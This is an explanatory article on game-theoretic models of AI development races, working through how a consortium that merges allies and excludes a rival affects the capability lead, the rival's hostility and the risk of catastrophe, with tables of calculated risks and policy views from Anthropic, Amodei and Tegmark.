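# AI race models: how excluding a rival changes capability gaps and investment in safety

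## What a race model contains and what exclusion changes in it

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which competitors choose how much safety to give up to finish sooner. In AI race models, the competitors may be companies or states, and the prize is being first to build a very powerful AI system. The danger is a disaster, such as loss of control over that system, that harms every competitor regardless of who causes it. Game theorists have applied such models to AI since at least 2013, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, which presents a small model that later authors still draw on.

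A merger that leaves somebody out would change such a race, and governments have begun to form AI coalitions that exclude rivals. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported from the Chinese side that by late November the United States and nine other participants in Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals, had signed a declaration on coordinating sensitive technologies. Because Pax Silica coordinates supply chains and does not create a joint laboratory, it involves much exclusion but little merging, whereas the models cover both.

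### Why precautions cost speed

Suppose two plumbing firms are each fitting gas pipes in one half of the same apartment block. The owner has promised the next contract to whichever firm finishes first. Testing every joint takes several days. A firm that skips the tests will finish sooner but has a one-in-ten chance of causing a leak that destroys the whole block, including the other firm's half.

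AI developers face a similar choice because safety work and faster progress draw on the same resources. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The three shares sum to one, so a chip that runs safety experiments is a chip that trains nothing new. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains the blunter claim that building artificial general intelligence without regard for safety is simply faster and easier. In a laboratory experiment Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reduced the trade-off to two buttons: a safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. (Their unsafe moves endangered only the player who made them,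 which is a real difference from the apartment block.)

Safety work need not always slow a laboratory down. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own, and some precautions presumably improve the product. Race models are about the precautions that do slow development.

States have made this kind of choice before. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller saw a possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained when the physicists went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one. That fear explains the start of the project better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

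### What an equilibrium is

Suppose the plumbers' contract is worth $100,000, and an explosion would cost each firm $100,000 and cancel the contract. If both firms test, each has an even chance of the contract, worth $50,000. If only one tests, the firm that skips testing can expect $80,000 (a 90 per cent chance of the contract, less a 10 per cent chance of the damage), and the firm that tests can expect to lose $10,000. If both skip, the chance of at least one leak is 19 per cent and each firm can expect $21,500.

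So a firm earns more by skipping testing whatever the other firm does: $80,000 rather than $50,000 if the rival tests, and $21,500 rather than a $10,000 loss if the rival skips. Both skip, and both end up worse off than if both had tested. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and competitors don't have to work it out in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to reductions by the others.

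Two things push the plumbers to skip: the prize, and the share of the danger that falls on the rival. When the first firm skips, it gains $30,000 and costs its rival $60,000, of which $50,000 is the rival's lost chance of the contract and $10,000 is the rival's share of the expected damage. The first firm has no reason to count either sum. Gan calls the neglected share of the danger the "hazard externality" and tries to compare its effect with that of the prize. In Gan's model, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the 69 is a result of the model. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of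 the extra risk from racing, and the externality for the rest. At a 25 per cent chance, the prize's share falls to 44 per cent. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates of any real laboratory's risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects a loss. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

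If the damage from an explosion rises to $420,000 for each firm, a plumbing firm's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival tests, the firm does better to test too ($50,000 against $48,000). If the rival skips the test, the firm still does better to skip it, because the block is in danger anyway and the firm might at least win the contract. There are now two equilibria, one where both firms test and one where both skip, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above $450,000, each firm tests whatever its rival does.

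The middle case resembles what some heads of AI companies say about themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the paper's model, when the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When the risk is relatively low, it wants to continue whatever the rival does.

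### The terms

A race model has *n* competing teams. The leader is the team with the highest capability, meaning the ability to build the technology, and a laggard is any team that trails it. The capability gap, or lead, written Δ, is how far the leader's capability exceeds the next team's. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), and a higher *s* slows the team down.

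Enmity, written *e*, is how bad a rival's safe victory is for a competitor, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Stafford and colleagues score a win as 0, a disaster as −1 and a rival's safe victory as −*e*. They remark that Britain would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. Enmity measures what a competitor stands to lose, so even a courteous government can have a high *e* if it expects a rival's victory to leave it defenceless. Neither they nor Armstrong and colleagues let *e* rise above 1, so neither model covers a competitor that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

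Most of these terms are now widely used, but their meanings vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has a frontrunner, a laggard, a Δ and an *s* between 0 and 1, but its *s* = 1 means a complete moratorium. For Armstrong and colleagues, *s* = 1 means that a team still builds the system and takes every precaution.

A consortium is a group of states or developers that pools its AI work and decides who may join. Excluding a rival means keeping it out of the consortium and withholding technology from it.

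### Three developers merge and a fourth stays outside

In a hypothetical race among four developers, A leads, and B, C and D are three, six and nine months behind A. A, B and C are allies, and they merge and exclude D.

If A, B and C stop racing one another, the number of racers falls from four to two, which should help, on the reasoning above. In Gan's model, each of *n* equal laboratories counts only one *n*th of the danger, so a laboratory that counted a quarter of it now counts half. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into safety when there are fewer firms. But if A, B and C sign a charter and keep trying to beat each other to the next model, there are still four racers. Both papers also study a whole industry growing or shrinking, which is not quite the same as a bloc facing an outsider.

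The lead may grow when A and B merge. Before the merger, A's nearest competitor was B, three months behind. Once B is a partner, the nearest competitor is D, so the lead immediately becomes nine months. Pooling staff and chips could lengthen it further, as could denying chips to D. If D had been only two months behind A, the merger alone would have left the lead at two months, and only pooling or denial could have increased it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, calls for denial measures, chiefly tighter export controls, to give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A longer lead gives the consortium time to take precautions or to get further ahead. Its effect on D is harder to predict, since D may conclude that the race is lost or cut corners to get back into it.

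D may also become more hostile. It might have tolerated a victory by A, expecting to buy the technology afterwards. Victory by a bloc formed to keep the technology from D is a worse prospect, and would raise *e*. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi and Yin (2026) cite observers who call the American demand a typical "zero-sum" manoeuvre. This is weak evidence about how much Beijing fears an American victory, which is what *e* measures. The direction of the change still matters, because enmity is the only quantity whose effect Stafford and colleagues can sign without conditions. More enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Enmity presumably falls inside the consortium, which is partly why Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects. However, they give every team the same enmity towards every other, so their model cannot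 represent a merger that reduces enmity among three teams but increases a fourth team's enmity towards them.

Finally, each side may know less about the other, because joint research stops, staff no longer move between the two camps, and both have more reason to hide what they can do. This could make safety better or worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they discover either that they are far apart, and compete less, or that they are close, and drastically cut safety to win. Rivals without this information can't make either discovery. The journal version (2024) adds that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk. For example, a consortium that is nine months ahead but believes it is one month ahead will behave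 like a team in a close race.

Exclusion therefore changes several things at once, and some of these changes can raise risk while others lower it. Fewer racers and a longer lead reduce the pressure on the consortium. Added hostility increases the pressure on D, and the loss of information can mislead either of them.

### The leader's safety, the laggard's safety and the total risk

A policy can make the leader more careful and the laggard less careful, and the overall likelihood of disaster may then rise, fall or stay the same. Arguments about exclusion often go wrong by treating these three quantities as one.

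Suppose, again with invented figures and leaving B and C aside, that A and D both work at a safety level of 0.8 before the merger, so each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it built the system. After the merger, the consortium feels secure and raises its level to 0.9, while D grows desperate and drops to 0.4. The leader's chance of finishing first rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The total risk of disaster then depends on whose system can cause one.

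| Whose system can cause the disaster | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's | 20% | 10% |
| Only the winner's, whoever wins | 20% | 20% |
| Both, whoever wins | 36% | 64% |

Depending on the row, the same two changes in behaviour halve the risk, leave it unchanged or nearly double it, and each row has a counterpart in the literature. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the danger depend on the frontier, the highest capability that any competitor has reached, so a laggard adds no danger until it takes the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory and ruins them all. Stafford and colleagues' model is somewhere between these two, because the competitor that deploys the more capable version gets the first chance to win or cause a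 disaster, and the other gets its turn only if neither happens. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much the eventual loser affects safety relative to the winner, and find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's relative effect is larger.

Even in the middle row, the total depends heavily on whether exclusion takes D out of contention. If D's chance of winning after the merger were 10 per cent instead of 20, the total would fall to 15 per cent, and at 30 per cent it would rise to 25.

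### Four positions

Anthropic and others who favour a long lead argue that a leader with fewer rivals close behind can be careful, and that a close race makes safety measures harder to maintain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue that a hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning will gamble, so the shared risk can be higher with a gap than without one. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees to stay out of the dangerous part of the race. In some cases, rivals can strike this bargain only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that if the shared danger is great enough, self-interest alone can lead rivals to hold back at the frontier, with the leader sometimes pausing while the laggard catches up.

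## A basic race model, and a consortium worked through it

All four positions depend on what happens when the number of teams, the lead and the enmity between teams change together. Armstrong and colleagues developed the simplest model that contains all three. They wrote it up in October 2013 as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and their article appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. The model and its solution take up about three pages, and a calculator is enough to work out the effect of a consortium.

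### The rules

Each of the *n* teams draws a capability, *c*, at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level, *s*. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

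Precautions lower a team's score, but they also raise *s*, the probability that the team collects its prize if it wins. *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, describes the model in a way that obscures this second effect. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, points out that no team would take precautions that only slowed it down.

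The model subtracts safety from capability, so both are in the same units. A lead of 0.1 means that the leader can be ten percentage points safer than its nearest competitor and still tie with it. The maximum capability, μ, is therefore the largest possible lead, and it measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, the most capable team possible would only tie with the least capable one if it took half of all possible precautions and the other took none. If μ is 5, leads are usually so large that skipping precautions gains a team very little. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines μ, and that people can at most influence it by steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

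Because enmity measures a rival's safe victory against a disaster, it also depends on how bad a disaster looks. Suppose a government values its own victory at 100, a rival's safe victory at 50 and a disaster at 0. The rival's victory would cost it 50 and a disaster 100, so its enmity is 50/100, or 0.5. If its scientists persuade it that a disaster would be far worse, say −100, its enmity falls to 50/200, or 0.25, although it likes the rival no better than before. A government can therefore become less "hostile", in the sense that matters here, out of fear alone. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the cost of losing control a variable of its own, and with only two choices, race or pause, it finds cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races on.)

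### When every team knows the line-up

In this example, the four developers are the same as before, with B, C and D three, six and nine months behind A. Three months is worth 0.1 in capability and A's capability is 0.4, so B, C and D have capabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both μ and *e* are 0.5. These figures are invented, but the capabilities are not unusual. If four values are drawn at random from the range 0 to 0.5 and ranked, their averages are exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

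Suppose A wants to take half of all precautions. Its score would be 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it a nearly 40 per cent chance of a safe victory and so a payoff of nearly 0.4. If B stays behind, A wins and the system is safe half the time. B gets half the value of a safe victory in those cases, so its expected payoff is only 0.25. B therefore overtakes. A would then have to cut its own precautions to get back in front, B would respond by cutting its own further, and so on.

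The descent stops when A reaches 0.2. To overtake A, B would have to go below 0.1, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.1. Staying behind gives B 0.1 (a 20 per cent chance of something worth 0.5). B no longer gains by overtaking, so A has no reason to go lower.

The general case takes three lines of algebra. If the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays as long as *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader settles at the highest level that does not tempt its rival:

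*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which means full precautions. A leader with a lead of 0.1 is completely safe if *e* is 0.1, half safe if *e* is 0.2 and one-tenth safe if *e* is 1.

The formula has two consequences that matter for a merger. First, it includes only the leader and the second team. C and D are further behind than B, so they would have to take even greater risks to win and are less tempted to try. A can therefore ignore them, and adding ten more developers behind D would change nothing. Second, if two teams are tied for the lead and both know it, Δ is zero and neither takes any precautions, even if their enmity is only 0.01.

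The number of teams still matters before anybody knows who will be ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that when more teams' capabilities are drawn from the same range, the top two are more likely to be close together. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is no larger than *e*, so that no lead exceeds the cap, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]. For four teams with μ = *e* = 0.5, that is 80 per cent.

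### When the teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that do not know even their own (no information). They meant the no-information case to describe AI research in 2013, when an organisation knew its staff and budget but had little idea how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

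*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, gives a rule that makes both cases easier to follow. A team should give up some safety if the percentage of safety it gives up, divided by the percentage increase in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it would lose if a rival won. When the rival it would overtake is equally careful, that share is *e*.

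With no information, all four teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each has a 25 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that level is 0.25. A team that drops to 0.24 gives up 4 per cent of its safety. Its score rises by 0.01 in a range 0.5 wide, so its chance of winning rises from 25 to 27 per cent, a relative increase of 8 per cent. Four divided by eight is 0.5, which equals the enmity, so the team neither gains nor loses and 0.25 is the equilibrium. In general, *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

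The number of teams affects safety for a different reason here. Cutting precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. So the more teams there are, the less each one worries about the danger of its own system.

With private information, a team's safety is proportional to its own capability, *s* = *c*/*k*, where *k* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). In the example *k* is 2.5, so A, with capability 0.4, would choose a safety level of 0.16, and D, with capability 0.1, would choose 0.04. A strong team can take some precautions because it can expect to be well ahead. The most capable team still wins, because its lead in capability is larger than the extra safety it chooses.

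These are the formulas for all three conditions:

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster, small μ | Average risk of disaster, larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *s* = μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Its own capability | *s* = *c*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)*k*], if μ < *k* | *k*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

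### Why knowledge makes this race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams have no information. In the example with four teams, the risk is 75 per cent with no information and 80 per cent with public information. The difference is far larger when skill matters more. At μ = 2, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions with no information, but run a 39 per cent risk of disaster with public information. Teams without information have to choose a level of precaution that suits the average race. Informed teams know when the race is close, and the leader must then drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

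In their abstract, they go further and say that danger rises with everything the teams learn, about themselves and about each other. Their formulas do not fully support this, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. In the example, the risk is 84 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 80 per cent when everything is public. Algebra on the two formulas shows that whenever μ is smaller than *e*, public information is at least as safe as private information, and the two are equal only at *e* = 1.

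For large μ the order reverses. With private information, a disaster requires a winner with low capability, so every team must have drawn a low one. This becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens, and the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, a disaster requires only that the top two teams have similar capabilities, so the risk falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/μ.

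How seriously to take these results depends on the rule that the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. The 2018 post calls this a cliff, because a team can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety, which is nearly always worth doing. Not knowing a rival's capability smooths the cliff, because a small cut in precautions then only slightly raises the chance of winning. A commenter who had summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter concluded that many other things could also smooth it, such as luck or a market in which the second product to arrive still earns a good deal. Since the real world has plenty of both, the commenter doubted that a little more information does much harm.

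That seems right, and it also counts against the most alarming prediction, that two friendly, evenly matched teams will abandon all precautions. They do so in the model because the slightest lead wins the prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* replaces the certain win with a probability, and the ranking of public and private information then depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

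### Four teams become two

A, B and C now merge and exclude D. The simplest way to represent the merger is to cut *n* from four to two. We represent the hostility that exclusion creates as a rise in *e*. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through such a case, so we calculated the percentages below from their formulas, with μ = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Four teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 |
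|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Its own capability | 84% | 78% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 80% | 67% | 83% |

If D is no more hostile after the merger than before it, the merger lowers the risk in every row. If D comes to see a consortium victory as no better than a disaster, the merger leaves the risk unchanged with no information, lowers it by about one point with private information, and raises it with public information.

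In the public case the merger stops helping once enmity passes about 0.83. The risk depends on *e*(*n* + 1), which was 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, before the merger. With two teams it reaches 2.5 again when *e* is 2.5/3. So enmity can grow by two-thirds before it cancels the benefit of going from four teams to two. A smaller merger leaves less room. If only A and B merged, leaving three teams, enmity could grow by a quarter, to 0.625. If two members of a field of ten merged, a rise of a tenth would be enough to cancel the benefit. (The calculation assumes that μ is below *e*, so that no lead reaches the cap.)

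The percentages are very high because μ is low, and they are not forecasts. The pattern also holds at μ = 2, which Bova and colleagues use for a race that is neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. With public information, the risk then falls from 39 to 23 per cent after the merger if enmity stays at 0.5, and rises to 42 per cent if enmity goes to 1. The turning point moves from 0.83 to about 0.92. With private information, the corresponding risks are 36, 19 and 33 per cent. With no information, the risk is zero throughout because every team is already at the cap.

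A merger can also be harmful without adding any hostility, though only in unusual circumstances. With μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 and private information, going from four teams to two raises the risk from about 3 to about 5 per cent. Only teams of low capability take risks there, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when four teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception but still consider mergers the most helpful way to change the number of competitors. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and the divided teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

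More recent work by Gan supports the general direction of the effect. Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace of research does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own, the existing ones may slow down as others join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Exclusion may also change what the teams know, which means moving between the table's rows as well as its columns. Suppose the four developers began with public information and the split leaves each side knowing only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5, the risk after the merger is 78 per cent instead of 67, so secrecy removes most of the merger's benefit. But at μ = 2, secrecy reduces the risk after the merger from 23 to 19 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing knowledge when skill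 matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which a consortium would need for any later agreement with D.

A windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues study, might offset the hostility that the merger provokes. Under the clause, whoever wins must give away a share of the profits. If the competitors value the good causes reasonably highly, losing the race is less bad for them, and this has the same effect on their precautions as a fall in enmity. For example, say enmity has risen to 1, both sides pledge half of the prize, and each rates the donations at 0.4 on the enmity scale, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Their formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.625. In the public case with μ = 0.5, the risk is 73 per cent (again our own calculation), compared with 83 per cent without the pledge and 80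 per cent before the merger.

Their clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed it, so the consortium would have to negotiate with the rival it had shut out. The winner must also keep its word, and they concede that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A charitable pledge is unlikely to do much to reassure a government that fears subjugation by a bloc of its enemies.

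### A longer lead against a more hostile rival

The averages above describe a merger before anyone knows who will be ahead. For a particular leader and laggard with public information, the formula *s* = Δ/*e* implies that, below the cap, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does.

Suppose the consortium is nine months ahead of D, so Δ is 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The consortium's safety level is then 0.6. It persuades its suppliers to stop selling chips to D, and its lead grows by a third, to 12 months, which raises Δ to 0.4. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the consortium's safety level would rise to 0.8. If the ban also raised enmity by a third, to 0.67, safety would stay at 0.6. If the ban raised enmity by half, to 0.75, safety would fall to 0.53, and the consortium would be less careful than before the ban, despite its longer lead.

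The model caps enmity at 1, so the harm that exclusion can do by raising enmity depends on where enmity starts. From 0.5 it can at most double, so a policy that more than doubles the lead must make the leader safer, however hostile the rival becomes. From 0.2 it can increase fivefold. A consortium with a lead of 0.3 over a rival at 0.2 already takes full precautions, so a longer lead would not make it any safer. If exclusion doubled the lead to 0.6 and raised enmity to 1, the consortium's safety would fall from 1 to 0.6. In this model, then, denying technology helps most when the rival's enmity is already close to its limit and least when the rival was fairly friendly to begin with. People who favour tight export controls presumably believe that the present rival is unfriendly, in which case their position is consistent with the model.

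The test is hard to apply because it compares the growth of a lead with the growth of enmity. An analyst can at least try to estimate a lead, such as 12 months, but nobody has a comparable measure of enmity. The test can therefore show that an argument for a longer lead is incomplete if it leaves out the rival's reaction, but not whether any actual export control passes.

### A merged team is not a fresh draw

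Cutting *n* from four to two misrepresents a merger, because it treats the consortium as one new team that draws its capability from the same range as every other team. The best of four draws from the range 0 to 0.5 averages 0.4, while the better of two averages only 0.33. In the table above, the strongest team's average capability therefore falls when three of the four developers merge.

A more natural assumption is that the consortium is at least as capable as its best member. The effect of the merger then depends on how capable the excluded team was relative to the others. The next table, also our own calculation, shows this for four developers with capabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Information is public, and all but one of the developers merge. Before the merger, the risk is 80 per cent.

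| Position of the excluded team | Lead after the merger | Risk, *e* = 0.5 | Risk, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| Third | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 40% | 70% |

Excluding the fourth-place team lowers the risk even if its enmity reaches the maximum, but excluding the second-place team does not, and any added enmity raises it. If the excluded team is chosen at random from all four, including the leader, the average risk after the merger is 65 per cent at *e* = 0.5 and about 83 per cent at *e* = 1, close to what the cruder method gave. The crude figures are therefore a fair guide to mergers in general but a poor guide to any particular merger, where which team is excluded matters more than how many remain.

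The table assumes that pooling adds nothing. If the consortium reached a capability of, say, 0.6 by combining its members' staff and chips, it would lead the fourth team by 0.5. It could then take full precautions at *e* = 0.5 and half of them at *e* = 1. Its lead over a team in second place would be 0.3 instead of 0.1, so the merger would help there too, as long as enmity did not triple. A capability of 0.6 is outside the range from which the model draws its teams, which is another reason not to treat a consortium as just another draw. Pooling may also go badly. One reader of *Superintelligence 28*, a software developer, thought the best programs come from small teams in a single office, and that an international project would probably be late, over budget and full of bugs.

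### A threat that is never carried out

The model leaves out enmity above 1, but this makes no difference under public information. At *e* = 1 the laggard is already prepared to give up all its precautions, so greater enmity could not make it cut them further. The leader stays ahead by setting its safety equal to its lead. A laggard that preferred a disaster to the consortium's victory would still finish second, so it could not cause one.

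The model relies heavily on the rule that the top score always wins. The paper gives no figure for the second team's safety in the public case, but it follows from the derivation. B must be ready to overtake A as soon as A becomes more careful, so B's level is *s* − Δ. In the first example that is 0.1, half of A's level. If enmity rises to 1, A's level falls to 0.1 and B's to zero. B then takes no precautions at all, but this causes no disaster because B never builds anything. Its only effect is to make A cut its own precautions to stay in front.

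At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard, B, would be worse off if it could commit to taking no precautions whatever happens. A would respond by cutting its own safety level from 0.2 to 0.1. B would still lose the race, and A's system would be more likely to ruin them both, so B's payoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Such a threat is believable only from a laggard that sees almost no difference between defeat and disaster.

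In reality, a team that is behind may get lucky, or may deploy a system it knows to be unsafe before the leader finishes. The trailing team's safety level then affects the risk directly, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

Some other simplifications are less serious. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements, such as imprecise information about capabilities, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, questions the more basic assumption that safety always reduces capability. If customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI requires long and close work with people, a safer product might also be the better one, and a team could gain ground by taking precautions. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and expected it to be most useful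 for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

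## The case that fewer racers and a longer lead make development safer

In the basic model, a longer lead makes a bloc safer if the lead grows by more than the rival's enmity does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for such a bloc, without using a formal model, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and gain a clear lead. It would then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark judged the strategy fundamentally flawed and reported that other people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

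In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei argued that a lead gives a country time to make its AI systems safe. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he said, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going. He also thought the common objection to American regulation, that China would then jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". A lead would answer this objection, because a country two years ahead might spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first. Accelerating to stay ahead would leave less time for care than holding the rival back, so Amodei favoured export controls, though he expected to need some acceleration too and admitted that the whole approach might be futile.

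The case rests on three claims, each of which could be true without the others: merging ends the races among the allies, a lead gives time for safety work, and a rival far enough behind gives up.

### Ending the race among allies

Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies can coordinate in a way that the United States and China cannot, because a legislature can put all the companies under the same law. On this view, the companies need not merge as long as something stops them from competing on speed.

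In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, that would help because a firm that spends more on being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, has less left for safety.

We can illustrate the argument with a simplified example of our own. Several equal firms share a fixed pool of resources. If the whole pool went into speed, AGI would arrive in a year on average. A firm's chance of being first is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and the chance that its system is safe equals the share of its resources that it devotes to safety. A safe victory gives the winner a payoff of 1 and every other firm 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. Payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value for each year of waiting.

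| Firms sharing the pool | Risk when AGI arrives | Each firm's expected payoff | Risk if the pool were a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.54 | 21% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.15 | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 27% | −0.07 | 26% |

The risk rises with the number of firms because each has more to gain from hurrying. If a firm with one equal rival spends 1 per cent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about half a per cent. With three equal rivals, the increase is about three-quarters of a per cent. A firm with no rivals only finishes sooner. So splitting the same pool among four firms instead of two raises the share that goes into speed from 21 to 27 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this fragmentation, and find that it increases both total speed and the risk of doom.

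In the paper's example, firms race at an expected loss when there are more than three of them, a threshold the paper calls the critical market size. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.07, but a firm that shut down while the other three raced on would expect to lose 0.20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more extreme version of this argument. In its model, the catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they decide when to deploy, and even a much worse catastrophe would not deter them.

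Extra resources make development safer below the same critical size and more dangerous above it. In the last column of the table, cutting the pool to a tenth makes two firms more dangerous and four firms slightly less so. In the example, two firms expect to gain from AGI, so they want it soon. With ample resources it will come soon anyway, so they gain less from further haste and can put more into safety. Four firms expect to lose from AGI and want it to come late. But when its rivals have ample resources, a firm that holds back delays AGI very little, so it may as well try to win.

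A government that limits every firm's computing power could therefore raise the risk if the industry has only a few firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capability. Advocates of a consortium want something fairly similar for its members.

The model's implications for the outsider are less clear. The results in the paper's abstract concern the number of firms and the resources each one has, not a gap between firms or a firm's hostility towards a particular rival. They support merging allies but provide little evidence about the effects of excluding anyone.

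Suppose that A, B, C and D in our example each hold a quarter of the resources, and that A, B and C merge, excluding D. The consortium now has three-quarters of the resources and D has the other quarter. The risk falls from 27 to 20 per cent, slightly lower than with two equal firms. But these payoffs give D an enmity of only 0.5. If exclusion raises it to 1, the risk goes back up to 26 per cent, and most of the merger's benefit is lost. If the consortium becomes equally hostile, the risk reaches 29 per cent, which is higher than before the merger.

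### When two is the worst number

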